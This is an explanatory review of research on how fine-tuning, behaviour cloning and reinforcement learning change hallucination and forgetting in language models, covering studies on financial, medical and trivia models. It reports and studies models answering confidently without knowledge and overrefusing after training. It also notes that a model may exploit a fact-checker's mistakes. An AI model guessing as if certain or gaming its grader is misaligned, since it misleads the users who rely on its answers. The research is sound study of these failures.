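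The study compared two tuned versions of the same base model but did not score the untuned one. Without training in when to decline, the original 7B model would probably have guessed at many of the questions that both tuned versions declined, and got most of them wrong. Both kinds of fine-tuning may therefore have reduced the number of wrong answers, though the mismatch would have made the reduction smaller.

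### Teaching a model about a new product

Companies sometimes fine-tune a model hoping it will learn their own documentation. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, tried this with Llama-2-7B-chat and 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library that was probably too new to have appeared in the model's pre-training data. They trained small adapters, about 1.2% of the model's parameters, for four passes over the training data.

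GPT-4 judged 18% of the tested model's answers wrong on test questions that closely resembled the training questions. It judged 24% wrong on 38 harder questions, each combining the content of two test questions. One of the harder questions was whether Lamini, which works mainly with text, can process audio and video, and the tested model answered that it could.

The researchers also tested 39 functions and other code terms from the library, in stages. Only the terms that passed one stage went on to the next:

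- The model gave an acceptable description of 23 of the 39.
- It named the right term for a described task in 9 cases.
- It picked the right term from a list of similar names in 1 case.
- It failed to recognise what this last term had in common with an equivalent one in another product.

At the start, the model described 20 of the 23 terms whose purpose is easy to guess from the name, such as a function for adding data, but only 3 of the 16 others. Much of its apparent knowledge was probably guesswork based on the names.

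These results show that the model learned little about the new functions, not that training made it hallucinate more. Porwal and colleagues didn't ask the untuned model the same questions, and it might well have done worse. They did give it the relevant documentation in its prompt and have it write the reference descriptions against which they judged the tuned model. This suggests that they trusted the untuned model to describe the functions when it had the documentation, but they didn't test this as an alternative to fine-tuning.

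### Invented figures in financial summaries

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, before and after specialist training. They trained one version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They trained a second version further, on 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 exercises in financial calculation. All three models then summarised 240 texts, including 80 from the annual reports that American companies file with regulators.

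The main measure was the share of summaries containing an amount of money that was not in the source text. This is hallucination in the sense of adding something a supplied document does not support, so the model did not need to remember any facts to avoid it. An automatic check flagged 5.4% of the original model's summaries, 82.5% of those from the model trained on financial writing and 90.8% of those from the model with the additional training. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 98%, but its detailed results give 90.8%.)

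One source text reported that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts of money. The original model repeated the 142% correctly, but the model trained on financial writing produced a revenue of 1.3 billion dollars, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of 1,038 million dollars. Similar phrases appeared in summaries of unrelated texts. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of this model's summaries, and half of the other tuned model's summaries contained the figure "USD 1011 million". Li and Liu conclude that the models had memorised stock phrases and figures from training and inserted them regardless of the input. The training examples were few and similar to one another, which probably encouraged this.

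This is strong evidence that narrow fine-tuning can greatly increase hallucination. The evidence that training on calculation made hallucination worse is weaker, as the results for the two kinds of source text show.

| Source texts | Original model | Trained on financial writing | With finance questions and calculation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amounts of money | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Amounts of money present | 11.7% | 69.2% | 91.7% |

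The whole increase comes from texts that already contained amounts. On texts without any, where every amount in a summary must be invented, the rate fell slightly. But the automatic check is less reliable when the source contains amounts. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real reports with amounts, although Li and Liu inspected them and found that the model had copied the amounts correctly. The check made no such errors on the original model's summaries of synthetic texts with amounts. On those texts, the rate rose from 58.8% to 95.0% with the extra training, so some of the increase is probably real.

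The extra training also used more data, 3,500 examples instead of 1,000. To check whether quantity alone was responsible, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing. Its rate was 64.6%, lower than with 1,000 examples, and they take this to rule out quantity as the cause. But this version often repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit, as it did in all 27 synthetic cases they inspected, which left it less opportunity to invent figures. The control gives no sign that more data of the same kind raises the rate, but the repetition may have exaggerated the 26-point gap between this version and the one trained with calculation exercises. That version's added material also included the finance questions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the calculation exercises.

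The same fine-tuning improved performance on other tasks. On a five-point quality scale that penalised unsupported figures, training on financial writing lowered the score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6, but raised it from 3.8 to 4.9 for listing a text's key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risks. Each task had only ten test cases, but the difference suggests that the damage depends on what the model has learned to include in an answer. It seems to have learned that a financial summary contains revenue and cash flow, and added figures for them when the source gave none.

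### Medical models

The best-known comparison of general and specialist models comes from medicine, but it is poor evidence about fine-tuning. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested seven general models and four medical ones. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The tests included nonsensical medical questions, multiple-choice questions with no correct option, and requests for the title of a research article given only its number in the PubMed database.

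Kim and colleagues argue that broad language and reasoning ability probably matters more than specialist data for reliable medical answers. That may be true, but the general and medical models differ in much more than medical training. The general models included recent systems from OpenAI and Google, some of which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The medical models included PMC-LLaMA and the 13-billion-weight MedAlpaca, both built on Meta's much older LLaMA models. Larger models can also memorise more details, such as article titles, whatever their speciality. MedAlpaca might hallucinate less than the LLaMA model it was built on and still do far worse than a new Google model. The comparison can help a hospital choose among existing models, but it doesn't show how medical fine-tuning would change a particular model.

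In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most of the medical models did no better than several general ones. The exception was MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, which often ranked second. The paper warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differ in architecture, scale of training and overall ability.

MedGemma also allows a fairer comparison, because Google built it on a general model, Gemma 3, and both are available in the same size. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* gives scores for the two versions with 4 billion weights. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy was 52.4% for Gemma 3 and 64.1% for MedGemma. Accuracy also rose from 45.7% to 55.7% on MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, and from 74.0% to 83.0% on questions about medical genetics. MedGemma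 did better on 12 of the 13 tests. The exception was college biology, where accuracy fell from 77.8% to 70.8%.

These tests measure accuracy, not hallucination directly. But because the model must choose one of the offered answers, a rise of 11.7 percentage points on MedQA means 11.7 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. This is good evidence that specialist training can reduce errors within its field, and the models compared were more closely matched than those in the comparison that favoured general models.

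It is less clear whether the gain extends to longer answers. In *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tasks, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's large general models. MedGemma did well at classifying disorders and answering multiple-choice questions, but it scored 81.7% on writing management plans, while the best general models scored about 96%. As with the other comparisons between unrelated models, this gap may reflect differences in size more than medical training.

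A higher score does not rule out new errors either. The decline in college biology suggests that MedGemma wrongly answered some questions that Gemma 3 got right, but only a question-by-question comparison could show how many.

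## How training teaches a model to answer without knowing

If the training answers contain facts that a model has no way of knowing, the model may learn to give specific answers whether or not it has grounds for them. This is one explanation for why training on unknown facts led to false answers in these experiments, even though most of those facts were true. Researchers call training on a person's demonstrations behaviour cloning, and the problem arises whenever that person and the model know different things.

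### Copying someone who knows more

Suppose a person writing training answers is asked when a small town's bridge opened. The writer looks in the town records and answers "1911". The training example contains the question and the year, but not the records or any sign that the writer needed them.

Training then scores the model only on its answer. The loss falls as the model gives "1911" a higher probability, and it falls by the same amount whether the model recalled the year or guessed it.

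The model can lower its loss on such an example in two ways. It can memorise that this bridge opened in 1911, or it can learn the pattern shared by all the examples it cannot answer. In that pattern, a question about an opening date gets a plausible year, stated without hesitation. Only the pattern carries over to new questions, so it shapes the answers people get when they use the model.

A short formula makes the point more exactly. Let *h* stand for whatever the writer knows and the model does not. The writer answers question *x* with probability P(y | x, h). The model has no access to *h*, so its best imitation is an average over everything *h* might be:

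P(y | x) = Σₕ P(y | x, h) P(h | x).

Sampling an answer from this average amounts to picking a plausible *h* at random and answering as confidently as someone who had checked *h*. "I don't know" gets almost no probability, because writers who had the answer never wrote that. Better imitation doesn't fix this, because even a perfect imitator would say "I don't know" exactly as often as the writers did.

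The same reasoning applies to skills. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies will use a calculator as rarely as they do, even though it needs one more often. Conversely, if the writer admits ignorance on a question the model could have answered, the model learns to hold back something it knows.

If a model knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and has a 5% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it will make an average of 57 errors by answering all 100.

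| Behaviour | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Answers only what it knows | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The stored knowledge is the same in both rows, so all 57 errors come from the habit of answering. The habit also adds three correct answers, which matters a good deal when the answers are scored.

### Schulman's talk and Goldberg's essay

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a language model as containing a graph of facts from its pre-training text, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "sci-fi". If that fact is in the graph, the model learns to report what it has stored. If the data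 also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer, *Solo*, is missing from the graph, the model learns to answer without knowing.

Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's replies would hallucinate more, because they would copy its answers without having its knowledge. Wee and Baghdadi later found more wrong answers in a similar situation, a trivia experiment in which a 7B model learned from a 13B model's labels.

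As a remedy, Schulman proposed using demonstrations to teach a model to express doubt, admit an error or question a false premise. Because the people writing the demonstrations don't know which facts the model has, they can't teach it when to do these things. For that, Schulman recommended reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expanded on Schulman's argument. Goldberg had been puzzled that anyone needed reinforcement learning, which is harder and more expensive than supervised training. Supervised training works well in practice, so Goldberg was unconvinced by the common objection that it penalises good answers worded differently from the one supplied. Goldberg found Schulman's argument much stronger, but only for questions that the model must answer truthfully from its own knowledge, not for creative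 writing or for tasks such as summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts. For questions about the model's own knowledge, Goldberg concluded that supervised training "teaches the model to lie" and that developers must use reinforcement learning.

That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports because it assumes that nobody can tell what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues later showed that repeated questioning gives a workable estimate. With that estimate, a developer can make "I don't know" the target answer for questions the model doesn't know the answer to, and train by imitation alone.

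Another reader of the essay objected that fine-tuning usually changes all the weights, so it teaches the model the missing fact, and the model is then right to answer "Solo" the next time. This is true of that question, but knowing one film's title doesn't help the model with the next unfamiliar film. A second reader cited results from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, in which the supervised versions hallucinated less than either the base models or the versions with further training on human feedback. A third replied that the advantage over the feedback-trained versions held only for the largest model. Such comparisons can't settle the question, because the versions differ in much more than whether their training answers contained facts the model didn't know.

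### What models do with unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test on Llama 2 7B, changing only the answers attached to unfamiliar training questions. For each TriviaQA question, they measured unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they used how low a probability the base model assigned to the correct letter.

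Their hypothesis was that a model learns a single "blind guess" for everything unfamiliar. If U is the set of unfamiliar training examples and sᵢ is the target for example i, the blind guess is the distribution P over answers that minimises

Σ_{i∈U} L(P, sᵢ).

The model's guess does not depend on which unfamiliar question it is asked. Under supervised fine-tuning, the guess is the mix of answers that the unfamiliar examples had in training.

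One experiment tested this by fine-tuning two models on multiple-choice exam questions. In the first model's training set, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but half the answers to unfamiliar questions were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C, whichever letter was correct. A preference for B and C contains no information about any exam subject, so the second model can only have learned it from the unfamiliar examples as a group.

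With TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues compared three sets of training answers:

- **True answers throughout.** The model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- **"I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions.** The model still answered most familiar questions correctly and increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones.
- **The same number of "I don't know" answers, but not matched to unfamiliar questions.** The model said "I don't know" at about the same rate however familiar the question was.

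Wee and Baghdadi's experiment could not rule out a simple shortage of examples of declining. The last result addresses this possibility, because two of the training sets had the same number of such examples, and only the model whose examples matched what it didn't know learned to decline at the right time. Similarly, in Becker and colleagues' experiment with conversational data, unknown claims in the training answers made refusals much rarer even though the number of refusals in training stayed the same.

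This is good evidence that the answers to unfamiliar questions in training determine how a model responds to unfamiliar questions later. But Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions, and many real questions are partly familiar. They also trained each model for one narrow task, so a general assistant may not have a single default guess for all unfamiliar questions.

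### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers, so it could discourage guessing, but only if guessing scores worse on average than saying "I don't know". OpenAI's 2025 paper on why language models hallucinate argues that the usual scoring encourages guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. The same is true for a model with a search tool whenever the search finds nothing useful.

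The paper examines ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its marking guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

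p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Ordinary grading corresponds to a threshold of zero.

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model in the earlier example scores 43 by always answering and 40 by answering only what it knows. If each wrong answer loses a point, always answering scores 43 − 57 = −14, while answering only what it knows still scores 40. Even a small deduction can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini narrowly beat the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, but deducting 0.05 points per error would reverse their order.

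This explains why developers who want high benchmark scores might prefer a model that guesses, but not how much benchmarks influence training. A test affects a model only if the model's developers train for that kind of score or use the score to choose between versions, and companies rarely publish how they make those choices.

Kang and colleagues tested the effect of the reward by training Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning under two scoring rules. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The first rule also deducted 3 points for abstaining, while the second gave abstaining 0. Under the first rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Under the second, it does so only if 2p − 3(1 − p) is positive, where p is the probability of being right, so p must be above 60%. A random guess among four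 options has an expected score of −1.75, which is better than abstaining under the first rule but worse under the second.

As these sums predict, the model trained under the first rule increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, and the one trained under the second increasingly abstained. So reinforcement learning can teach a model either to guess or to abstain, depending on the rule.

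### Rewarding long answers

Developers rarely have a correct answer to check every reply against, so they often train a reward model to predict the score, which introduces another source of error. Schulman pointed out that OpenAI's reward model learned which of two replies people preferred, but gave little indication of how much more correct the better one was. Raters sometimes lacked the information to check a claim, so training could reward whatever sounded right.

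A reward model is a fine-tuned language model, so it may also learn to guess blindly about unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues found that reward models increasingly rated unfamiliar claims as true when the unfamiliar examples in their training data were all true, and as false when those examples were all false. The first kind of reward model is dangerous because it gives high scores to made-up claims that it cannot check.

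They then tried to prevent this in biographies and plot summaries of films and books. They trained one reward model on answers written by GPT-3.5, a stronger OpenAI model. Those answers would include true claims that Llama did not know. They trained the other on answers written by Llama itself. Llama's claims about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. FActScore's automatic fact-checker labelled both sets of answers, giving 2 points for each true fact and deducting 3 for each false one.

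| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| With reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| With reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The last model made at least as many true claims as the supervised model and far fewer false ones, so it did not reduce errors simply by writing less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The last model wrote only that *Sam and Friends* was a series of short films featuring puppets, and only "short films" was wrong.

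These are substantial improvements, but the same fact-checker supplied the training labels and the final scores. If the fact-checker makes systematic mistakes, the model may have learned to exploit some of them. The experiment also used reinforcement learning specifically to improve factual accuracy, while many developers use it mainly to improve mathematics, coding or general helpfulness.

### Olmo 3 after each stage of training

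The published copies of Olmo 3 let researchers follow one chat model through a more typical training sequence. Becker and colleagues tested the 7B version after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, using 500 biographies and the 500 varied subjects of WildHalu.

| Stage completed | Biographies refused | Supported biography claims | Share supported | WildHalu refusals | WildHalu share supported |
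|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 7 | 77.9% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 25 | 76.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 29 | 78.5% |

The biographies clearly improved. The percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from roughly 10,500 after SFT to 6,200 after DPO and 4,500 in the final model. The final model made slightly more supported claims than the SFT model, even though it wrote 271 biographies instead of 491.

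Refusals probably account for some of this improvement but not all of it. If they accounted for all of it, 51.8% of the SFT model's claims would already have been correct for the 271 people the final model wrote about. The SFT model's overall score was 30.7%, so if its biographies were all about equally long, only about 5% of its claims about everyone else could have been correct. That seems too low, because even a mostly invented biography tends to get a few things right, such as the person's nationality.

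The part of the training that helped is harder to identify. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 during DPO, before reinforcement learning began. In many of Olmo's DPO pairs, both replies came from other models, so the training did not score Olmo's own guesses the way Schulman and Goldberg had in mind. The preferred replies may simply have contained more refusals to answer questions about obscure people.

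The WildHalu results are also evidence against a general cure. The share of supported claims hardly changed, and the final model declined only 29 subjects. It may have had less reason to decline, since most of its claims about the WildHalu subjects were supported from the start. But it may also have learned to be cautious about people in particular. Goldberg had warned that a model can learn to refuse a whole category of questions, which is only a weak substitute for recognising what it doesn't know.

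### When reinforcement learning encourages guessing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is the right-or-wrong grading that OpenAI's paper criticises, used as a training signal. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward because all the problems had solutions.

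The researchers tested the models on problems without a definite answer. They made some of these by having another model, o3-mini, remove a key detail or make it vague. In one problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the model is asked which number it was. In the original, the numbers began with 1. Without that detail, several answers are possible, but a model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

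Refusals fell after training in all four models. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, one model's refusal rate dropped from 30% to 8%. The models were not very cautious before training, so it removed only a modest ability, but the scoring argument does predict a drop.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, where a model earned the point only by refusing to answer. The table shows how often each model refused unanswerable questions after ordinary training and after training with this mixture.

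| Model | Word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

Three of the models changed a lot. The fourth, a small mathematics model, refused most unanswerable problems only once they made up 30% of the mixture. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by no more than five percentage points, although it fell by up to ten on one contest with only 40 problems.

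Shi and colleagues found that training on mathematics also made the models refuse factual questions, and they conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The evidence is incomplete because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had started refusing most factual questions would get the same scores as one that could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

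The reward could also encourage too many refusals. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a problem is unanswerable and has a 5% chance of solving it if it is answerable. Refusing earns 0.1 points on average and attempting earns 0.045, so the model does better by refusing even though the problem is probably answerable. Goldberg had already named excessive refusal an open problem for both supervised and reinforcement learning.

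Other studies find that the effect depends on the whole sequence of training. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the factual questions in SimpleQA and TriviaQA to compare models that write out a long chain of reasoning with versions that do not. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the pairs.

| Models compared | Training for reasoning | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
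|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B → DeepSeek's distilled version | SFT on a stronger model's reasoning | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

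All four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests, while those with only one kind mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues describe the declines as more hallucination, but refusals and failures to answer lower accuracy just as wrong answers do. Guessing alone can't explain the declines, because a model that guesses more should get slightly more answers right. As an explanation, Yao and colleagues report that models with only one kind of training tended to repeat the same faulty line of reasoning, and that those with only reinforcement learning also gave final answers that did not match their reasoning.

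One of the four pairs, Qwen3-32B, uses the same weights with reasoning switched on and off. Its improvement therefore shows the benefit of reasoning before answering, but doesn't show what training did to the model's knowledge.

Reinforcement learning can also damage the information about how likely an answer is to be right, which a model needs if it is to abstain below a certain confidence. OpenAI's paper reproduces results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often they were correct, and afterwards the match was worse. Yao and colleagues found a similar problem in the models with only one kind of training, whose internal activity also contained less information about whether an answer was correct. A well-designed penalty for errors may therefore work poorly if earlier training has damaged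 this information.

### Errors on facts the model knows

A habit of guessing explains errors on questions that a model can't answer, but models also make mistakes when they have the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which recent models had to choose between two similar scientists, given a description that fitted both except for one decisive detail. One prompt asked them to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and described a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. A model could still choose Einstein, apparently because his name is so strongly associated with the theory.

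Error rates over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many cases the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Models had to choose between two names, so the test doesn't measure how often they would abstain. But it shows that some confident errors come from failing to use knowledge rather than lacking it, and teaching a model to admit ignorance may do little to prevent those errors.

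The behavioural account also has difficulty explaining the lost answers in the fine-tuning experiments. After training on Unknown facts alone, the model that Gekhman and colleagues tested got 44% of HighlyKnown questions wrong, although it had answered them reliably before. A model that guessed only when it lacked an answer would still have got these right. The account can explain the loss only if the model also learns to give plausible answers where it could have recalled the right one. Accuracy also fell on relations absent from the training data, which is consistent with such a general habit. However, the model that Kang and colleagues trained on true answers to unfamiliar questions still answered most familiar questions correctly, and an experiment with random identifiers, described in the next section, provides more direct evidence against such a habit.

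## How new facts disturb facts already stored

Interference is another possible cause of lost answers. A language model stores all its facts in the same weights, so changing the weights to add one fact can damage others. Kaplan and colleagues tested this explanation against two others. The behavioural explanation is that the model learns a habit of answering without knowing, in which case training on any unfamiliar facts should do equal harm. The capacity explanation is that the weights have limited room and new facts push out old ones, so the harm should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If interference is the cause, the harm should depend on how similarly the model represents the new and old facts.

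### Invented cities and random identifiers

The researchers used only one kind of question, which country a place is in, and invented all the places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a real country at random and used the same question wording and training settings for names and identifiers.

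Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on between a thousand and a million of these facts, and the model learned all of them, both with city-like names and with identifiers. They measured forgetting on real places held out of training, as the drop from the highest accuracy reached during the run. Accuracy fell by 39 percentage points with a million city-like names, but by 0 to 4 points with identifiers, however many facts the model learned.

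The simplest behavioural account, a habit triggered by the form of the question alone, can't explain this difference, because both kinds of training gave the model the same practice in naming a country for an unfamiliar place. A narrower habit might still explain it, if the model learned to name any plausible country when it sees something that looks like a city and to treat identifiers as a separate case.

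Changing the answers had almost no effect on forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, again using a million facts. Forgetting stayed between 38 and 41 points for city-like places and at about 4 points for identifiers.

They also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. A model represents each name as a vector, a long list of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The table shows the average similarity to real cities in the model's last layer before any fine-tuning, and the forgetting after training on 10,000 facts of each kind. The middle column shows the output of a simple classifier that estimates from the vector whether something is a city. Real cities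 averaged 0.91.

| New places | Similarity to real cities | Estimated probability of being a city | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| City-like names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| City-like names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence for interference. Forgetting rises with similarity at every step, and the similarity can't be a by-product of the training because the researchers measured it in the untuned model. But the experiment doesn't show which kind of similarity matters. Kaplan and colleagues call it semantic, but each replaced piece makes a name less like a city's in both meaning and spelling. The test also covers only one kind of fact in one small model.

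If the result holds more widely, teaching a model a company's part numbers would probably damage old facts less than teaching it the names of new staff, because those names resemble the names of thousands of people the model already stores facts about.

### Running out of room

A shortage of capacity can't explain the loss of 39 points. Picking one of 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits of information (log₂ 200), so a million such facts take about 8 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with 1.5 billion weights could therefore store 3 to 6 billion bits, and the new facts would need less than 0.3% of that. Because they need so little, the experiment was not a hard test of the capacity account, and the small loss with identifiers doesn't show that capacity never matters.

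Marek and colleagues found that learning new material can damage what a model already knows when the model is nearly full. They trained two copies of a model with 6 million weights on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on more Spanish, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on text it had generated itself. The lightly trained copy improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained copy could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

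These scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it answers factual questions correctly. Still, the heavily trained copy is a realistic case, since developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. In other experiments, the same penalty removed most forgetting and had a much larger effect than model size did. So a full model may have to forget something when it learns, but models with spare capacity also forget, and something else must cause their forgetting.

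### A simple model of shared storage

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat a language model's factual memory as a single table of numbers, W. Each subject *x*, such as Milan, has a vector k_x, its key. Each answer *y*, such as Italy, has a vector u_y. The memory is the sum, over all stored facts, of the answer vector times the key:

W = Σₓ u_{f(x)} k_xᵀ,

where f(x) is the stored answer for *x*. To answer a question about *x*, the model computes a score for every possible answer,

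s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x,

and gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, multiplying W by Milan's key would return exactly the vector for Italy. Real keys overlap, so the result also contains a little of the answers stored for similar places.

Fine-tuning the model on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds one more product to the table. For a single training step with learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the change is

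ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ.

Here ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer for Bergadena. Once the model gives Greece a probability near 1, ū is almost equal to u_Greece and the change shrinks to almost zero. This fits the finding that forgetting levels off after a model has learned its new facts.

The same change alters the scores for Milan. Multiplying ΔW by Milan's key gives, for any answer *y*,

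change in s_y(Milan) = η u_yᵀ(u_Greece − ū) × (k_Bergadenaᵀ k_Milan).

The first factor depends only on the answers. The second factor, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the change reaches Milan. Assigning an identifier to Greece changes the table by the same amount, but less of that change reaches Milan if the identifier's key overlaps less with Milan's.

Suppose η is 0.1, the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the model initially gives Greece almost no probability for Bergadena. One step then raises the score of Greece for Milan by about 0.07 if the overlap is 0.7, and by 0.01 if it is 0.1. If Italy leads by 0.5, a single step with Bergadena has no effect a user would notice. But eight similar steps with an overlap of 0.7, all towards Greece, would raise its score by 0.56 and make the model place Milan in Greece.

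In the experiment, the new places belonged to many different countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancelled out. What remains behaves like a random disturbance, and Kaplan and colleagues show that its variance is at most proportional to η²S/d, where d is the length of the vectors and S adds up the squared overlaps between Milan and all M new places:

S = Σⱼ ρⱼ² = M × (average squared overlap).

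With m for the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, the chance of forgetting is then roughly

g(m / (η√(S/d))),

where g is a function that falls as its argument grows. More new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate all make forgetting more likely, and a larger lead makes it less likely. This also gives a reason why MaybeKnown facts suffered heavier losses than HighlyKnown ones, since their correct answers presumably had smaller leads.

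### Where the formula fails

The formula correctly ranks the four kinds of names at 10,000 facts each. It fails when the numbers of facts differ, at least if the measured similarities are used in place of the overlaps.

| Training data | S from average similarity | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 city-like names | 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000 | 10.3 |
| 1,000,000 identifiers | 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 202,500 | at most 4 |

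On these figures, a million identifiers should do much more harm than ten thousand names, but they did less. Using averages doesn't cause the mismatch, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so S can't be above 10,000 for the names, and for the identifiers the average of the squares can't be below the square of the average.

Kaplan and colleagues say their account is qualitative and predicts orderings, not exact amounts. They say the identifiers are harmless because S grows slowly for them. But by the raw similarities, S grows 40% as fast for identifiers as for city-like names, which isn't slow enough to explain why they are harmless. The comparison in the table is also about order, so calling the account qualitative doesn't fully answer the problem.

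*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible repair. In its related model, every key has a part shared with all the others and a part of its own. Through the shared part, each new fact pushes all the old ones in the same direction, but these pushes largely cancel when the new answers are spread evenly over the possible answers. Kaplan and colleagues balanced their countries this way. If much of the 0.45 similarity between identifiers and cities comes from such a shared part, that part would do little harm, and only the remaining similarity would count. For example, subtracting 0.43 from both similarities gives an S of 400 for the million identifiers and 784 for the ten thousand names, which is the right order, but 0.43 was chosen here to produce that order. Testing the repair would require measuring the shared part directly.

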